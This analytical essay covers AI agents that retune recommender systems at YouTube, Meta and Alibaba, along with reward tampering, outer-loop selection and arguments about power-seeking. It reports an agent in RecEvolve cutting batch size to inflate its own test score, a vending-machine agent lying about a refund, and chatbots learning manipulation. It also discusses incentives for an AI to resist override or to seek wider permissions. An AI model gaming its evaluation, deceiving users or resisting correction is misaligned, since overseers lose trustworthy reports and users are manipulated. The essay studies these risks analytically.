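Google, Meta, Alibaba and other companies run agents that change the recommender itself. These agents edit the ranker's settings, its training code or, in some cases, the definition of the reward it is trained to maximize. One accepted change can alter the lists that every user sees, whereas an agent that books a room for Ines affects her and a guesthouse.

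### Two levels of optimisation

Suppose the company that runs Ines's video service mainly cares whether she will still use the app in a few months. Engineers can't easily train the ranker on that goal, because the result arrives late and depends on much besides the videos. So they train it on minutes watched, giving it a point for each minute she watches tonight. They then compare versions of the ranker in an A/B test, which gives different versions to randomly chosen groups of users, and keep the version that does best on the company's own measures.

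Wang and colleagues describe this as two nested problems. The lower one is ordinary training:

θ*(Φ) = argmin L(D; θ, Φ)

Here D is the logged data, θ is the ranking model's weights and L is its training error. Φ is the configuration, which includes the learning algorithm, the shape of the network and the definition of the reward. The upper problem is to find the best configuration:

Φ* = argmax M(θ*(Φ)), subject to G(Φ) ≤ C

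M stands for the business metrics the company measures on live users, and the condition keeps costs such as training within a limit. Training the ranker solves only the lower problem, while a slower process, the outer loop, works on the upper one.

Engineers ran outer loops by hand long before they had agents. OneRec's developers, for example, run one when they keep the versions of their model that do well on a seven-day measure of activity. Agents make these loops faster. On YouTube, the manual process produced between one and ten experiments a week, and the agents produce about a hundred.

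### YouTube's two agents

YouTube's system has an offline agent and an online agent, both built on Google's Gemini models. The offline agent starts a new run each day and activates every five minutes to propose changes, launch training jobs on the latest data and score the results. The online agent runs once a day. It ranks all the candidates so far, trains the most promising ones, assigns live traffic to them and shuts down experiments that no longer look promising.

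The agents share an "experiment journal", a record of every configuration tried, with its offline score and any live results. In a test where the agents tried to improve the learning algorithm, those without this history did worst of all the variants, behind even a smaller Gemini model that had the full history. The agents also needed an instruction to balance exploration, exploitation and innovation. Without it, they tended to propose a learning rate of 0.1 and then one of 0.11.

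The offline agent works through "personas", each a prompt with its own tools. One improves the learning algorithm, another the network's architecture and a third the reward. The first two can score a change by whether it lowers the training error, but the reward persona can't, because changing the reward changes what the error measures. For example, a ranker trained to predict only clicks will have a lower error than one trained to predict both clicks and satisfaction, simply because predicting clicks alone is easier.

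The reward persona therefore starts by querying user logs for patterns, such as whether people watch shared videos for longer. It then rewrites the reward formula, trains a ranker on it, and scores that ranker on a separate measure, such as how closely its predictions match the videos that people went on to watch for a long time.

The persona's main published discovery was to multiply the existing formula by a new factor that indicates whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site. The system later spent two weeks adjusting four numerical settings in the reward. Engineers had worked on those settings for several months without finding values that improved both of the company's main metrics. The agents had no offline score for this task, so they relied entirely on live experiments.

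| Change | YouTube-level metric | Surface-level metric |
|---|---|---|
| New learning algorithm | +0.06% (0.03 to 0.09) | +0.12% (0.05 to 0.19) |
| New network architecture | +0.06% (0.02 to 0.11) | +0.14% (0.08 to 0.21) |
| New factor in the reward | +0.05% (0.02 to 0.08) | +0.17% (0.13 to 0.22) |
| Adjusted reward settings | +0.05% (0.01 to 0.08) | +0.21% (0.13 to 0.29) |

The ranges are 95% confidence intervals. A "surface" is one part of the site, here the page where people watch videos. Three other launches on the same surface had no significant effect on the YouTube-level metric.

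Google reports that the agents' launches on average outperformed 64% of the previous six months' manual launches on the YouTube-level metric, and 73% on the surface-level one. This is a respectable result, but it covers only launches. The agents ran many more experiments, and the comparison leaves out all failed attempts, both the agents' and the manual ones.

Wang and colleagues don't name the two metrics. They describe the goal as long-term user satisfaction, although the reward persona's stated objective is to find signals that predict engagement. *Alignment Myopia in Generative AI* (2026) argues more generally that recommender research mostly defines "long-term value" as retention or sustained engagement, which can rise while people's well-being falls.

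Engineers supply the initial research idea and review the live results at the end. In between, the agents can try a new reward on real users. The published prompt for the online agent tells it to keep one metric from rising by more than 1%, but a language model can fail to follow an instruction. Unless other software also enforces the limit, the reviewers have to notice when the agent exceeds it.

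### Meta's CORAL

*CORAL* (Azhar, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at Meta with a much narrower choice of actions. It was first used on a video service that gathers candidates from several retrieval sources, each with a share of a fixed budget. Every three days, a language model receives statistics about each source, its own decisions from the last three cycles, and the measured effects of those decisions. It can then propose raising or lowering each source's share within set bounds.

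A separate numerical program, the optimiser, checks the proposal against the budget. Suppose the total budget is 3 and the model proposes shares of 1.4, 1.2 and 0.7 for three sources. These add up to 3.3, so the optimiser replaces them with the closest shares that fit, which would be 1.3, 1.1 and 0.6 if closeness means ordinary distance. This keeps the shares within the budget whatever the language model proposes. The system then applies the new shares to the live recommender and records the effect for the next cycle. The model's weights never change, so any improvement comes from the records of earlier decisions it is given.

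The first proposal slightly increased watch time but not the number of viewing sessions. The second moved too much of the budget at once and had no measurable effect. After several more cycles, viewing sessions rose by 0.16% and watch time by 0.15% in an A/B test on millions of users, at no extra serving cost. When the agent set separate shares for different kinds of user, sessions rose by 0.23% among new users with little history. Azhar and colleagues give no confidence intervals for these gains.

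On another Meta service, the agent decided how much computing to spend on each group of users. Its first round saved millions of dollars a year. The second round extended the same change to more groups and increased the savings by 44%, with no significant change in engagement. The language model bill for each deployment was tens of dollars.

A person currently supervises the loop, but Azhar and colleagues expect automated guardrails to take over gradually, including feasibility checks, limits on the size of each change, and safety constraints. Software can check a budget, for example by verifying that three shares add up to 3, but it is much harder to verify that extra sessions come from better videos and not from a habit Ines would like to break. The agent's memory also covers only nine days, so it would contain little sign of a habit that took months to form.

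### Searching for a better model

Other systems search for a better model offline before anyone tests it on users. *EvoRec* (Mu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) describes four agents at Alibaba that do this over up to 50 rounds. One reads research and proposes a change, another writes the code, a third turns the record of past rounds into reusable advice, and the fourth coordinates the work.

Several rounds changed the loss function, which defines the error that training is meant to reduce. With one new loss function, the model's top ten included a person's next choice 1.18% more often, while with another it did so 0.82% less often. In a seven-day live test, the final model raised advertising revenue by 1.85% and the click-through rate by 1.02%.

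In *RecEvolve*, Pan, Rungta and colleagues (2026) at Google ran 41 autonomous experiments on a large retrieval model in about two days. The best version improved a standard ranking score by about 20%. Much of the gain came from giving more weight to videos that people watched for longer. In a live test, a measure that Pan and colleagues call user satisfaction rose by 3.77%, though they don't define it or give a confidence interval.

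In a separate session, the system raised its score without improving the recommender. In the test, the model has to pick out the video a person watched from among the other videos in the same batch of data. The system cut the batch from about 8,000 examples to about 1,000, which left fewer wrong answers and raised the chance of a correct random guess from about 1 in 8,000 to about 1 in 1,000. Engineers noticed and reversed the change.

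### Editing a reward and tampering with one

An agent that rewrites a reward may sound like the standard example of an AI system corrupting its own reward. *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) lists three forms of reward tampering: rewriting the reward function's code, influencing the people whose feedback trains it, and manipulating its inputs.

YouTube's reward persona rewrites reward code, but the ranker that earns the reward has no action that edits it. The persona succeeds only if a ranker trained on the new reward does well on other measures, which the persona isn't supposed to control. As long as it doesn't control them, making the reward trivial to earn won't help it.

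The difference would disappear if the agent could also change how its work is measured, for instance by editing the journal entries or the code that computes the live metrics. The smaller batches in RecEvolve came close to this, because batch size was a legitimate setting to change but also determined how hard the system's own test was.

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) would probably class this as input tampering, where a system changes how the measured quantity relates to the real task. The paper treats input tampering as one way of gaming a badly specified reward, so the two labels overlap. The system had no instructions against changing the batch size.

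It would also disappear if one system chose the videos, edited the reward for choosing them, and learned from that reward. The easiest way for such a system to score well would be to set the reward to its maximum for every list.

A less obvious case is agents that revise themselves. Kuaishou's *AgentX* (2026) uses records of past runs to update the agents that design its experiments. *DualEvolve* (Gao, Mou and colleagues, 2026) revises both the recommender and the workflow that its agents follow, and adds a separate signal for the quality of the experiments. These systems aim to produce better experiments, but if their revisions extended to what counts as a successful experiment, the agents would be setting the criteria for judging their own work.

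A measure can also drift without any agent exploiting it. *AutoLR* (2026) calls one form of this the "KEEP ratchet". A useless change looks good by chance, the system keeps it, and the lucky result becomes part of the baseline for later comparisons. The record then shows steady progress that nobody can reproduce. Running experiments faster makes this more likely. If a system ran live tests on a hundred useless changes, each with a 95% confidence interval, two or three would show a significant gain by chance.

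Developers protect against these problems in different ways. *Weight Coding* (2026), which lets agents edit a recommender's weights directly, tests the edited models on days, videos and metrics not used in the search. The gains shrank on later days but stayed positive. A test on a fixed set of videos would probably have exposed the smaller batches too. AutoLR leaves live tests and full launches to people. In *A/B Agent* (2026), human experts can block a strategy that threatens the system, but they don't judge whether its benefits are real.

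None of these precautions rules out an agent that leaves every measure intact and improves its results by changing the people being measured.

### How an outer loop can restore a long horizon

Myopic training is one safeguard against user tampering. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) shows how an outer loop can undo it. Auto-induced distributional shift means a system's effect on its own future inputs, such as its users' tastes or the mix of people who use it.

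They separate an incentive's existence from its effect on a learner. An incentive is present if some behaviour would improve performance. It is hidden if the learner behaves as though it weren't there, and revealed if enough training would lead the learner to act on it. Myopic training hides a ranker's incentive to change users but doesn't remove it.

To test how well this works, Krueger and colleagues built a game in which a learner plays against its own previous move:

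| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting raises the current round's reward by 0.5, whatever happened last round, but lowers the next round's reward by 1. A learner that always defects therefore averages −0.5, while one that always cooperates averages 0.

A myopic learner should therefore defect. Cooperation is the warning sign, because the learner gives up reward now to be in a better position later. Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated news recommender made a similar trade-off when it showed left-wing users articles they wouldn't click on.

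Simple learners with a discount factor of zero almost always defected. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which trains many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth and slightly changes every learner's settings. The rewards stayed the same and each learner still had a discount factor of zero, but the learners often cooperated when populations were large and copying was frequent.

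For example, if one of two learners habitually defects and the other habitually cooperates, the defector earns −0.5 in the last round of an interval and the cooperator earns 0, so the outer loop copies the cooperator. Each learner's own training still pushes it towards defecting, but the copying can push harder towards cooperating.

Judging learners over a very short period did not prevent this, since cooperation appeared even when the outer loop selected after every round. A learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated a round ago, so it is already benefiting when the outer loop measures it. By the same logic, a month-long A/B test that counted only the final day would still credit a ranker for whatever it had done to its users in the preceding weeks.

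The same correlation misled a Q-learning algorithm with a discount factor of zero and no outer loop. In three of five runs, the algorithm kept cooperating 80% to 90% of the time. A discount factor of zero therefore doesn't guarantee myopic behaviour, even in a game with two moves.

Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news service. Its users grow more interested in whatever topic appears at the top, and they visit less often if the top article doesn't interest them. The recommender is a small network that learns to predict clicks. When an outer loop selected among 20 such recommenders for accuracy, accuracy rose faster, but users' interests and the mix of people using the service also changed faster. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained with the outer loop caused more change than equally accurate ones trained without it.

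After a few hundred steps, usually only one type of user was left. Clicks are easy to predict once a service has driven away everyone except, say, football fans. Krueger and colleagues stress that they built these shifts into the simulation, and the shifts also happened without an outer loop. The experiment shows that selection can make such shifts faster and larger, but it doesn't show that real readers respond this way.

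### From the simulation to live systems

The outer loop in that experiment could copy a successful learner's weights. The agents at YouTube and Meta change configurations instead, which is a coarser form of selection. CORAL can only reallocate budgets, so it could favour a source whose videos happen to be habit-forming, but it couldn't train a ranker to find such videos.

YouTube's reward persona can make a ranker pursue long-term retention more directly than the mechanism Krueger and colleagues studied. Suppose it found in the logs that people who watch angry political videos are more likely to return next month, and it added a factor to the reward that favors those videos. Even a completely myopic ranker would then show them to Ines tonight, because the outer loop would have made next month's benefit part of tonight's reward.

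The pattern in the logs could be a coincidence, since angry viewers may have more free time. In that case, the change would probably fail a live test, but it would pass if the videos brought people back by making them angrier.

YouTube's ranker already looks ahead over a session, and an outer loop could extend that horizon to the days or weeks it takes to get business metrics.

The design of the live test also matters. If Ines stays with one version of the ranker for a month, that version gets the credit for any lasting change it causes in her. If the company moved her to a different version every day, other versions would get most of the credit. Krueger and colleagues propose a similar method, context swapping, which rotates learners among copies of the environment. It brought cooperation in their game almost back to normal but didn't work well in the news simulation. Swapping would also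 be awkward for a company that runs long tests to learn how its changes affect people over time.

Selecting for long-run results can also protect users. Microsoft's *Pitfalls of Long-Term Online Controlled Experiments* gives the example of a search engine that returns worse results. People search more at first because they haven't found what they wanted, but eventually more of them leave. An outer loop that counted searches over a week might keep the worse results, but one that counted users over a year probably wouldn't. However, a long horizon doesn't protect users from harm that makes them stay.

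Nobody appears to have shown that an outer loop has restored this incentive in a deployed recommender. The papers on the YouTube, Meta, Alibaba and RecEvolve systems report that metrics rose, but not whether the systems changed what users want, which an ordinary A/B test can't determine. *TourMart* (2026), a study of travel chatbots, notes that steering a traveller to an unsuitable hotel with a higher commission produces the same signal, a booking, as finding a better match.

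Companies can measure lasting changes they cause in their users. At Google, Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015) studied "ads blindness" and "sightedness", which are changes in how readily people interact with the advertisements beside search results, in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. Their work doesn't show that an automated loop selected a version because of such changes.

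A company could adapt the comparison suggested for the feed experiments, in which two groups end up seeing the same posts. One group would first spend some months with rankers that an outer loop had selected for long-run results, and the other with rankers not selected this way. The agents' launches at YouTube each moved its site-wide metric by less than 0.1%, so the test would need a very large number of users, and only the platforms could run it.

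## Testing the argument against each design

An agent that adjusts a reward formula may have only a few possible actions, while a generative retrieval model has hundreds of billions, most of which do nothing. Whether the restricted-action-space argument still applies to a design depends on what the extra actions can do.

The table compares each design with a plain ranker, and its last column refers to the premises of the reconstructed argument by number. Premise 2 limits the system to lists of existing items. Premise 3 rules out outputs that help it gain resources, keep running or avoid correction. Premise 5 rules out any other dangerous change that would raise its later reward. This premise is already false for some rankers, since a simulated ranker gained clicks by polarising users.

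| Design | New actions? | More reach? | Longer-lasting effects? | Changes its own later options? | Effect on the premises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Generative retrieval | Only codes for existing items | No | No | No | None |
| Conversational recommender | Yes, free text | Yes, through what people believe and agree to do | Not from one conversation, but it can renew them | Only if a user grants something | 2 fails; 3 and 5 weaken |
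| Content-generating recommender | Yes, new items | Somewhat, since it needn't wait for a creator | Yes, if it stores items for reuse | Slightly, by adding to its catalogue | 2 fails; 5 weakens; 3 barely changes |
| Agent with read-only tools that returns a list | Yes, searches and look-ups | Very little | Only through its memory | Slightly, through what it learns | Almost none |
| Agent that can buy, send messages or request access | Yes | Yes, sometimes without persuading anyone | Yes | Yes | 2 and 3 fail; 5 weakens |
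| Agent that reconfigures the recommender | Yes, though often only a few | Yes, to every user at once | Yes, until somebody reverses the change | Yes, if later runs build on earlier ones | 2 fails; 3 and 5 depend on what it can edit |

The row for generative retrieval applies only while software outside the model filters its output. If the operator started showing people any sentences the model wrote, the system would belong in the next row, even with the same model.

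Premise 3 is weaker for a chatbot but does not fail completely, because Ines can refuse anything the chatbot asks for. But if an agent has standing permission to spend, a single approval from Ines covers many later purchases.

Tool-using agents need two rows because "agentic" covers both AgenticRec, which looks up information before ranking 20 products, and an assistant that books a weekend in Lisbon. The last row could be split the same way. Premise 3 holds fairly well for Meta's CORAL because it only moves shares of a fixed budget and a separate program enforces the limit. YouTube's reward persona can change what the ranker is trained to optimize, which makes premise 5 much harder to defend. Premise 3 would be false for an agent that could also edit its own permissions.

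Real products may combine several rows, so an assessment has to cover the combination. For example, an assistant can ask Ines in text for access to her calendar and then use that access through its tools. Neither a chatbot without tools nor a tool without text could do both.

### Nine outcomes against three

A small calculation shows the difference between adding actions and adding reach. It assumes that only final outcomes earn reward and that the rewards are independent draws from one continuous distribution. Under these same assumptions, keeping Ines was the best choice for k/(k + 1) of random reward assignments.

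Suppose an assistant can recommend videos that lead Ines to take up baking, football or the news, and it has one sentence for each recommendation. If it learns a thousand ways to phrase each one, all with the same effect, it has 3,000 sentences instead of three, but the best result it can obtain is the same. Turner and colleagues call two actions equivalent if they lead to the same next states with the same probabilities. Their theorems compare the futures an agent can reach, so equivalent actions add nothing to the comparison.

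Suppose the assistant can instead ask for access to Ines's calendar. With access, it could bring about any one of nine other outcomes, such as a weekly class or a standing lunch with a friend, but it would have to give up the three that come from videos. There are now twelve possible outcomes, each equally likely to have the highest reward. Nine of them require access, so asking for it is optimal for

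9/12 = 3/4

of random reward assignments. A single request is more likely to be the best choice than all 3,000 sentences together.

Real permissions usually add options without removing any. If access kept the three video outcomes and added six more, asking for it could never be worse than not asking, assuming the request itself carried no penalty. Asking would be strictly better whenever one of the six new outcomes had the highest reward, which happens in six of nine cases.

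In both versions, the assistant can choose which outcome to bring about once it has access. Without that control, the advantage disappears. Suppose access led to one of the nine outcomes at random, the videos led to one of the three at random, and rewards were spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then neither choice would be more likely to be optimal. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow proves more generally that an agent facing a single decision between two acts is as likely to prefer one as the other if its desires are random and symmetrical around a common average.

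This is a reason to rate a conversation above a generated video. The conversation can adjust after each of Ines's replies, while the video could produce the same outcomes only by luck.

The calculation also needs a horizon long enough to include the outcomes. Turner and colleagues note that an agent with a discount factor of zero compares only the rewards of the next states. If those rewards come from the same distribution, an action gains no advantage from leaving more options open afterwards. A myopic recommender with a button for requesting calendar access would have more reach than a ranker, but no general tendency to press it.

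### What the count leaves out

The 9/12 figure comes from counting each outcome as one state. Suppose the designers instead distinguished ten versions of each video habit, for instance by Ines's favourite channel, and a random reward could differ between versions. There would then be 30 video outcomes and nine others, so asking for access would be optimal in only 9/39 of cases, or about 23%.

In his exchange with Ofer, Turner argued that the environment determines the answer to such questions once engineers have fixed what the system observes and outputs. Thorstad's *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* describes a harder case, in which engineers actually change the environment. They replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that an agent can move around in but never leave. In each state it does something like counting sheep. If Dreamland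 is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour going there.

One could accept this conclusion, but then designers could remove the danger by telling agents about Dreamland. One could instead reply that a sophisticated agent would notice that all the sheep-counting states are much alike and treat them as it would treat being shut down. Thorstad has considerable sympathy for the second response, but accepting it means giving up the idea that the number of states predicts behaviour.

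That lesson seems to apply to recommenders. If a video service showed one of a thousand different farewell screens when someone closed an account, a ranker rewarded for minutes watched would get no more reward for losing users than before.

A further problem is that an agent acts on its own goal, not on rearrangements of it. Thorstad gives the example of a man who could help an old lady across the street or rob her, and who values helping at 1 and robbery at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but this doesn't mean he could easily have become one. Listing more crimes he could commit would increase the share of rearrangements that favour crime without making him any more likely to commit one.

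Engagement isn't a randomly drawn goal either. Suppose a recommender's reward is minutes watched, and its videos can lead to habits of 40, 55 or 70 minutes an evening. Asking for calendar access wouldn't increase its reward if none of the nine calendar outcomes yields more than 60 minutes, but would if one of them yields 90. In both cases, there are nine outcomes with access and three without. Turner and colleagues warn that rewards without bad incentives may be hard to specify.

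### Wide action spaces and the case against convergence

These limits also apply to systems that can do far more than a ranker. If the restricted-action-space argument fails for a shopping agent, we lose one reason for reassurance, but that doesn't show the agent will seek power. Several philosophers doubt that the general arguments for power-seeking support conclusions as strong as people have drawn from them.

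Thorstad points out that something can be useful for many goals without many agents pursuing it. Money would help him with plenty of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Even if power is useful for many goals, he argues, Turner and colleagues' theorems don't support the claim that agents would pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently. Their results mainly concern avoiding shutdown, which would help explain why a dangerous system was hard to stop, but not why it became dangerous. They only conjecture that agents will accumulate resources at others' expense.

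Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne argue that a country may seek power without trying to destroy every rival, partly because it may give some weight to the welfare of people elsewhere.

This is a serious objection to arguments for catastrophe, but it gives less support to the weak form of the restricted-action-space argument, which is that a recommender will not pursue resources at all. A shopping agent that sought permission to spend money because doing so earned it more points would be a counterexample, even if the sum were small.

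Gallow separates the value of having something from the wisdom of pursuing it. Being a billionaire might help him achieve his ends, but he is unlikely to try to become one, because he values the time it would take more than the money. The agent that earned one point per purchase faces a similar choice. Without standing permission to spend, it earned six points a month, and with permission it would earn ten. Suppose that when it asks, Ines either agrees or stops using the agent altogether, and p is the chance that she stops. Asking is worthwhile only if

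10 × (1 − p) > 6

which means p must be below 40%. An agent whose users dislike such requests may do better never to make one, even though the permission itself would be valuable.

To test the general thesis, Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. He finds that she would be biased towards leaving less to chance, preserving her own desires and keeping more choices open for later. He does not find a bias towards survival, cognitive improvement or gathering resources. In one illustration with three acts, the first bias supports only a weak prediction, since the act that leaves least to chance has about a 38% chance of being chosen, compared with 33% and 29% for the others.

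He also proves that in a one-off decision with n available acts, Sia has at least a 1/2ⁿ⁻¹ chance of choosing any given act, or 12.5% when there are four. This holds if the possible outcomes are described in enough detail to record which act Sia chose. Random desires therefore leave some chance of both a request for more access and a harmless alternative.

The bias against leaving things to chance could matter for an agent that can either book a class directly or try to persuade Ines to book it, because booking directly leaves less to chance, other things being equal. But Gallow warns that this bias has no simple connection with resources or survival, and a disruptive agent might leave less to chance by ending its own life.

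It can also be unclear which of two positions gives an agent more power. Tarsney represents each position by the gambles it makes available, where a gamble assigns a probability to every possible outcome. If one position offers all the gambles of another and some extra ones, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose it. Gaining information never removes gambles if the agent gives up nothing to get it, because the agent can ignore what it learns. Read-only access to a calendar, obtained on those terms, would therefore help the agent, or at least not harm it.

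Most choices involve giving something up, however. Suppose Ines could spend Saturday in one of four ways. One permission would let the assistant rule out any one of them, leaving the other three equally likely. Another would let it raise the probability of any one to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the rest. Which is worth more depends on the assistant's goal:

| Goal | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome more likely |
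|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are worth 1 and one is worth 0 | 1 | 5/6 |
| One outcome is worth 1 and three are worth 0 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An easy-to-please agent wants to avoid the one bad result, while a hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one good result. Tarsney generalizes this example to prove that no complete ranking by power can predict the choices of agents with unknown goals.

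He thinks convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. A shopping assistant is far from that position. He expects the thesis to be relatively uninformative in a world with many competing actors, where pursuing power takes resources and carries risks.

Two further papers question steps in the argument. *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* considers accounts of what it means to "promote" a goal, based on probability and on fit, and finds that neither supports a dangerous form of convergence. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* argues that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, although Gallow finds a bias towards doing so. If the timing argument is right, a recommender could be perfectly rational and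 have no instrumental reason to resist an engineer who changed its reward.

None of this protects users from a goal that itself favours manipulation. For example, if angrier viewers watched more, the goal of maximising minutes watched over a long horizon would favour making viewers angrier.

### Replies that need fewer assumptions

In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, Turner and Tadepalli (2022) drop the assumption that agents act optimally. They ask whether changing a system's settings can redirect it from one set of outcomes to another, a property they call retargetability. The settings might be a reward function or numbers that affect the system's choice in some other way.

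In the calendar example, suppose a setting favours one of the three video outcomes. The nine calendar outcomes split into three groups of three. Swapping the rewards of the video outcomes with those of each group in turn produces three different settings that favour access. So for every setting that favours the videos, at least three favour access, which agrees with 9/12.

The result covers some very simple systems. A program that ignored its reward and picked one of the twelve outcomes at random would also reach a calendar outcome 9/12 of the time. By contrast, a program that always chose the videos would not be retargetable, because no setting would redirect it.

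Retargetability also makes the restricted-action-space argument more precise. Engineers can retarget a ranker from baking videos to football by changing its reward, but they can't retarget it to request calendar access because it has no output that makes the request. Adding such an output would make that retargeting possible. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more useful learning algorithms will also be more retargetable.

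Their result addresses the complaint that real systems aren't optimal, but not Thorstad's objection that an agent doesn't act on rearrangements of its goal. It still relies on counting settings, and the people who build recommenders don't choose settings at random. YouTube's outer loop is somewhat closer to what the theorem describes because it tries many rewards, but a language model proposes those rewards and live results determine which are kept.

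In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) tries to make the argument without relying on random goals. Suppose an agent has a settled goal that takes time to achieve, and people may override the agent before it finishes. If an override would make the agent less likely to achieve its goal, the agent would expect to do better when an override is less likely. The direction of this effect doesn't depend on which settled goal the agent has.

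Clark then draws a distinction that closely fits the restricted-action-space argument. If the agent can make an override less likely, and would gain more than it loses by doing so, it has an incentive to act. If no such action exists, Clark calls the lost value a "regret". A ranker with a long-term goal might do better if engineers never retrained it, but if none of the lists it can show would affect their decision, the prospect of retraining doesn't change which list it shows. A chatbot that could ask people to complain about the retraining might have an incentive to do so.

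An agent could make people less likely to override it without harming anyone, by becoming a system they depend on. The sycophantic GPT-4o update was released partly because trial users liked it, although this is no evidence that the model flattered people in order to be released.

Clark's argument doesn't apply to an agent that expects human correction to help it, and engineers often retrain a recommender to increase what it is rewarded for. It also doesn't apply to a system like OneRec, whose objective has no term for later visits. Clark concedes to Gallow that predicting behaviour requires knowing an incentive's size as well as its direction. As a reply to Gallow, the argument shows, without any assumption about random desires, that an incentive can exist, but it doesn't show how often that incentive would outweigh everything else.

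### Strategies a model may already have

Apart from their action spaces, many newer recommenders differ from older ones in that they start from a language model trained on a huge quantity of human writing. They may therefore begin with some representation of flattery, pressure and deceit, whereas a learner without that background has to discover what works by trial and error.

Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender began with three possible actions and a table that contained no information about whether opposing articles could polarise people. A learner picking sources at random would begin an episode with seven right-wing articles about once every 2,187 (3⁷) episodes. A simulation can easily run that many, and the learner could also build the strategy from shorter sequences.

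Learning to write text by trial and error from scratch is hopeless, because a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰ ten-token messages, and almost none of them make sense. A pretrained model, however, writes fluent replies from the start. If one reply in a thousand flattered the user, a sample of 5,000 would contain about five, and training on users' ratings could make such replies more common. Turner's reassurance that a learner may never stumble on a rare action is therefore weaker for a model that already takes that action occasionally.

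The evidence that this happens is indirect. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, a chatbot became harmful within a few rounds of training on simulated feedback, which seems too fast to have learned persuasion from scratch. In the e-book experiment, an instruction to persuade was enough to change how chatbots described both sponsored and unsponsored books. The vending-machine agent lied about a refund when its instructions mentioned only its bank balance. In all three cases, the models could apparently produce the tactics before being rewarded for them in the task.

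But these models had also gone through further training after learning from general text, and none of the three experiments separates the effects of the two stages. Researchers could test this better by training two similar language models, one of them on text with examples of manipulation removed. They could then train both on the same user ratings and compare how quickly each became manipulative. If both took equally long, the examples in the original text would matter less than this account suggests.

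The same text also contains much about why manipulation is wrong. Thorstad asked GPT-4o to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. When he suggested infecting everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. He argues that systems with this kind of understanding are less likely to exploit a badly specified goal than the simple agents in many well-known examples.

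A conversation like this shows that a model can recognise a terrible plan when somebody describes it, but not how the model would behave after thousands of rounds of training that rewarded a subtler one. The chatbot in Williams and colleagues' study had already had safety training, and adding more during the experiment helped little. A language model could correctly explain why something is wrong and still learn to do it if training rewarded it.

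Pretraining could matter even for a system that only ranks items. AgenticRec is a language model that returns a list of products. A similar system for news might already have learned in pretraining that certain stories make partisans angry, and could use this to choose a sequence of articles without first discovering the effect through clicks. It would choose from the same lists as any other ranker. With a short horizon, it would still have no incentive to plan such a sequence, but if engineers lengthened the horizon, it might need much less experience to find one.

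### Means, incentive and learned behaviour

A recommender has the means to manipulate someone if its outputs can manipulate them, and an incentive to do so if manipulation would improve its results. It can have both without having learned to act on that incentive.

The e-book chatbots with neutral instructions had the means to persuade, since they differed from the persuasive chatbots only in their instructions. Clark's "regret" is the reverse case, where a system has something to gain but lacks the means.

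An agent can also have both without learning to act on them. For example, the simple myopic learners in Krueger and colleagues' game almost always defected.

Learned behaviour can even go against the stated objective, as it did when a Q-learning algorithm with a discount factor of zero kept cooperating in some runs of the same game. More broadly, Turner and Tadepalli argue that reward changes a network during training but doesn't ensure that the finished network will try to maximise reward in new situations. Nobody can therefore read a trained recommender's goals directly from its reward formula, whether the formula looks worrying or harmless.

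Each question therefore needs its own evidence. Randomised experiments can measure how well a system can persuade people, and a causal diagram can show whether an objective creates an incentive. To find out what a system has learned, researchers have to examine the trained system. For the assistant that can ask for Ines's calendar, they could train one copy where calendar access leads to extra reward and another where it doesn't, and compare how often each one asks.

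## Ways to narrow the actions or remove the incentive

A company that doesn't want its assistant to seek access to Ines's calendar can remove that request from the assistant's possible outputs, or change the training so that access earns no extra reward. Removing the request works whatever the assistant has learned, as long as other software enforces the limit, but Ines loses the feature even when it would help her. Changing the reward keeps the feature, but works only if the company has chosen the right reward.

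### Limits on actions

The simplest limit is to let a recommender show only existing items, so that it can't generate new content to increase its reward. Constrained decoding can enforce this even for a model that generates item codes. The commercial cost may be modest, since generated videos and a new reward together added only about 1% to advertising revenue at Kuaishou. Viewers with unusual needs could lose more, because nobody may have filmed a bread lesson for an oven as small as Ines's. A ranker can also still influence people through its choice of items, as Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulated recommender did with three news sources.

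An operator can also make a chatbot fill in fixed sentences instead of writing its own. The chatbot would complete a template such as "This video takes __ minutes and needs __" with details from the catalogue, and staff could read every template before launch. This removes invented claims, leading questions and requests for favours, but also much of what makes a chatbot useful. If Ines asked whether she could replace the butter with oil, the chatbot would have no template for the answer.

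Some influence would remain in the choice of template. If the operator approved both "It takes only 50 minutes" and "It will use up nearly your whole hour", a system rewarded for clicks could learn which wording to attach to which video. Approving only one neutral wording for each fact would prevent this. In the e-book experiment, chatbots with neutral text didn't steer people significantly more than a search page did, so templates might remove most of the influence that conversation adds, though the experiment didn't test them.

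Requiring approval before spending prevents an agent from charging Ines's card for something she hasn't seen. Approving purchases takes her attention, and if she has to approve many routine ones, she will probably check each less carefully. A spending limit takes less attention but can allow more spending than she expects. If she sets a limit of $50 per purchase but no monthly total, twenty purchases could cost her $1,000. Even when spending requires approval, the agent still chooses which rooms she compares and can take free actions, such as messaging a guesthouse, without asking her.

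A similar limit for agents that tune the recommender is to deny them write access to live settings. The agent can propose a new reward formula, but an engineer has to install it. This prevents the agent from affecting every user at once by itself, but it slows experiments. Meta's CORAL is a compromise that can change live settings only within a budget that a separate program enforces. But if engineers approve whatever raises retention, they are still selecting rankers for their long-run effects on users, much as the outer loop did in Krueger and colleagues' experiments.

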